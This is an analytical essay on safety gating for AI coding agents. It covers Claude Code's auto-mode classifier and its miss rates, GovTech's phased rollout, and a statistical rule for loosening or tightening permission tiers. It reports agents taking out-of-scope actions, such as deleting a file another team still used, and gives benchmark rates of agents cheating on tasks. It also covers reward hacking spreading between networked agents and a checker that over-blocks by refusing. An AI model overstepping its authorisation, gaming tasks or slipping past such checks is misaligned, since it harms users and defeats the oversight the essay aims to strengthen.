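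Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer sessions with fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but these users chose the mode, so it may not be the cause of the difference. The company has good evidence that auto mode catches more clearly dangerous commands than an inattentive reviewer does, but much less evidence about how often auto mode allows a disaster.

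### Independent tests and the value of a clear request

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's and attributes the difference to its workload of deliberately ambiguous tasks.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested the automated checks in Claude Code and two competing products on tasks such as cleaning up old files (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 35% to 72%. Across the three products, 132 of 143 such actions broke a limit that neither the user's request nor any tool output had stated.

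The remedy was to add one sentence to the request naming the environment, owner and component the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's check fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When the three agents did the tasks again with this sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Few safeguards take so little effort, but the sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, and a real user may not know every limit in advance.

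The study also supports Willison's point about non-determinism. Claude Code's check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

### What stayed blocked

Auto mode still blocks many actions by default, such as releasing software to production, deleting cloud storage data in bulk, granting access permissions and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. In many cases, the user can lift the block by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous.

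Sending code or secrets to an outside destination belongs to a stricter category that the classifier is designed never to approve. To send them anyway, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary software applies before the action reaches the classifier.

Anthropic has loosened the default tiers for some actions and tightened them for others. In March, the classifier blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By November, auto mode allowed this by default, though it still checked what the agent was pushing. Meanwhile, Anthropic added blocks for actions such as reading the host machine's credentials. Neither of its articles gives a failure rate for pushes to the main branch, so the published measurements are better evidence for auto mode's checks as a whole than for the decision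 to allow these pushes by default.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its experiment suggests that this review is useful only if the reviewer pays far more attention than the testers did. A deployer could send approval requests for these changes to a named engineer, state what the command would destroy, and occasionally test the engineer with a planted request.

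### GovTech's phased rollout

Singapore's GovTech changed the exposure instead of the permission rule. It introduced two coding assistants, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, the first phase had three limits:

- Only GovTech's own employees could use the assistants.
- The assistants couldn't connect to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections.
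- They could work only on systems that weren't critical infrastructure and had limited access to data.

During this phase, GovTech built central logging, tested its safeguards with simulated attacks and drew up a list of approved outside tools. The second phase extends access to developers in other agencies, then to vendors and contractors. GovTech's developers get new tools before the rest of the government. GovTech also lets users run some commands in a sandbox without approval, to reduce the burden on reviewers.

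This approach keeps the worst possible loss small while evidence accumulates, because a mistake in the first phase could damage only a low-risk system. Anthropic also moved in stages, from volunteers to individual and team plans and then to large organisations, but it sorted people by subscription, which has little to do with how much damage their agents could do. Anthropic did publish failure rates, while GovTech's case study gives no error counts and no threshold for starting the second phase. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the first phase produced evidence of safety before it ended.

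### A rule for promoting an action

A deployer could combine GovTech's limits with Anthropic's measurements. It would move an action to a less restrictive tier when:

upper bound on the failure rate × worst credible loss ≤ budget per action

The upper bound comes from tests or supervised use. If the record is clean, it is about 3/n after n runs, so the deployer needs n to be at least three times the worst loss divided by the budget. Suppose an agent performs each type of action 10,000 times a year and the deployer accepts an expected loss of $10,000 a year for each type, or $1 per action:

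| Action | Worst credible loss | Clean runs needed | Time at 10,000 runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has saved versions | $200 | 600 | 3 weeks |
| Push code to a shared branch | $5,000 | 15,000 | 18 months |
| Delete a database that staff can restore | $20,000 | 60,000 | 6 years |
| Delete a database permanently | $10 million | 30 million | 3,000 years |

The rule treats every failure as the worst one, which makes it cautious but spares the deployer from estimating the tail index. The deployer still has to choose a worst credible loss, which can be as arbitrary as Weitzman's cap unless software enforces it. That loss has to include the additional harm ruin would cause, and the budgets for all types of action have to fit within one total.

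If an automated check misses at most 30% of the agent's dangerous actions, the number of clean runs required for pushing code falls from 15,000 to 4,500. The 30% figure is the upper end of the range for Anthropic's 52 cases. With this lower requirement, any dangerous action the agent attempts must count as a failure, even if the check blocks it.

Two bookkeeping errors would make the bound too low:

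- **Unnoticed failures.** UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses an automated monitor to find cheating by AI models and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. If a deployer's monitoring notices only half of all failures, a clean record supports a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n.
- **Restarting the count after a failure.** An agent that fails once in 5,000 pushes has only a 5% chance of completing 15,000 without a failure. If the deployer starts again after every failure, the agent will eventually pass by luck. Old failures should stay in the record unless the deployer has fixed their cause.

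### Demotion and new measurements

Demotion should be much faster than promotion. One severe failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If an agent that qualified after 15,000 clean pushes fails on push 20,000, the bound times the $5,000 loss is about $1.19. That exceeds the $1 budget, so the rule automatically demotes the action.

With 100,000 pushes on record, the result would be only $0.24, which wouldn't by itself require a demotion. The deployer should still demote the action until it knows the cause, because the failure may come from a situation the record barely covers, such as a stray credential. The demotion should apply to every agent that shares the faulty model, tool or credential. A few days of extra approvals usually cost far less than a second severe failure.

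After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions manually. This is a small automatic demotion, but approving the next action restores auto mode. If users approve that request as readily as the testers did, the demotion provides little protection.

The old record also loses much of its value when the model changes. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a 25-scenario test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and the results vary widely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent asked to free up space deleted a file another team was still using. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

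| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and two Gemini 4 models from the same month differ by more than a factor of two, so a clean record with one model is weak evidence about the next. A deployer can't use these rates in the promotion rule, because cheating isn't always harmful and the deployer's own tasks will differ from those in the test.

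Changing the checker can matter as much as changing the agent. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind Claude Code's check with a stronger one, the new model refused to answer whenever the second stage called it. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but false blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) placed agents in networks of 256. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A failure rate measured on a single agent may therefore greatly understate how often the same agent fails in a team.

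IMDA suggests scaling the review to the change, with a light review for small prompt edits and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. This is sensible, but frequent updates limit how much evidence a deployer can gather from live runs. If a deployer replaces its model every six months, the agent in the table completes only 5,000 runs of each action before the count starts again. Even with no failures, that record would justify promoting only actions whose worst credible loss is below about $1,700. For anything more severe, the deployer needs to simulate runs, reduce the possible loss or rely on a safeguard that doesn't change with the model.

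### Actions that the rule may never release

One objection is that this rule would keep the most severe actions restricted forever, because no deployer will observe 30 million permanent deletions and forecasts from near-failures are too uncertain to replace those observations. Dayos, for example, might never be able to release some of its forbidden tickets.

Keeping an action in the "ask first" tier may be more dangerous than letting a good automated check decide if people approve 86% of dangerous commands, as the testers did. A fairer test might compare the agent with the current process. If engineers make a severe mistake once in 1,000 deletions, an agent needs only about 3,000 deletions without one to show that it is probably no worse.

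Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it measured auto mode against ordinary users. But a process that is safer than people can still be too dangerous. An agent that fails a third as often per deletion as an engineer but makes ten times as many deletions causes more than three times as many failures, and a shared fault could make them all happen on the same day. The comparison with people is a good reason to replace a bad reviewer, but the deployer still needs to use the budget to decide how many such actions to allow.

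Reducing the loss from a severe action is probably easier, in most cases, than proving a tiny failure rate. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval methods for coding agents inside software that rolls back any command the approver blocks. A deployer could similarly replace permanent deletion with a move to storage that the agent can't empty for 30 days. If this cuts the worst credible loss from $10 million to $20,000, the number of clean runs needed falls from 30 million to 60,000, and a simulation could supply that many. A person would make the final deletion, after having a month to notice that the data still mattered.
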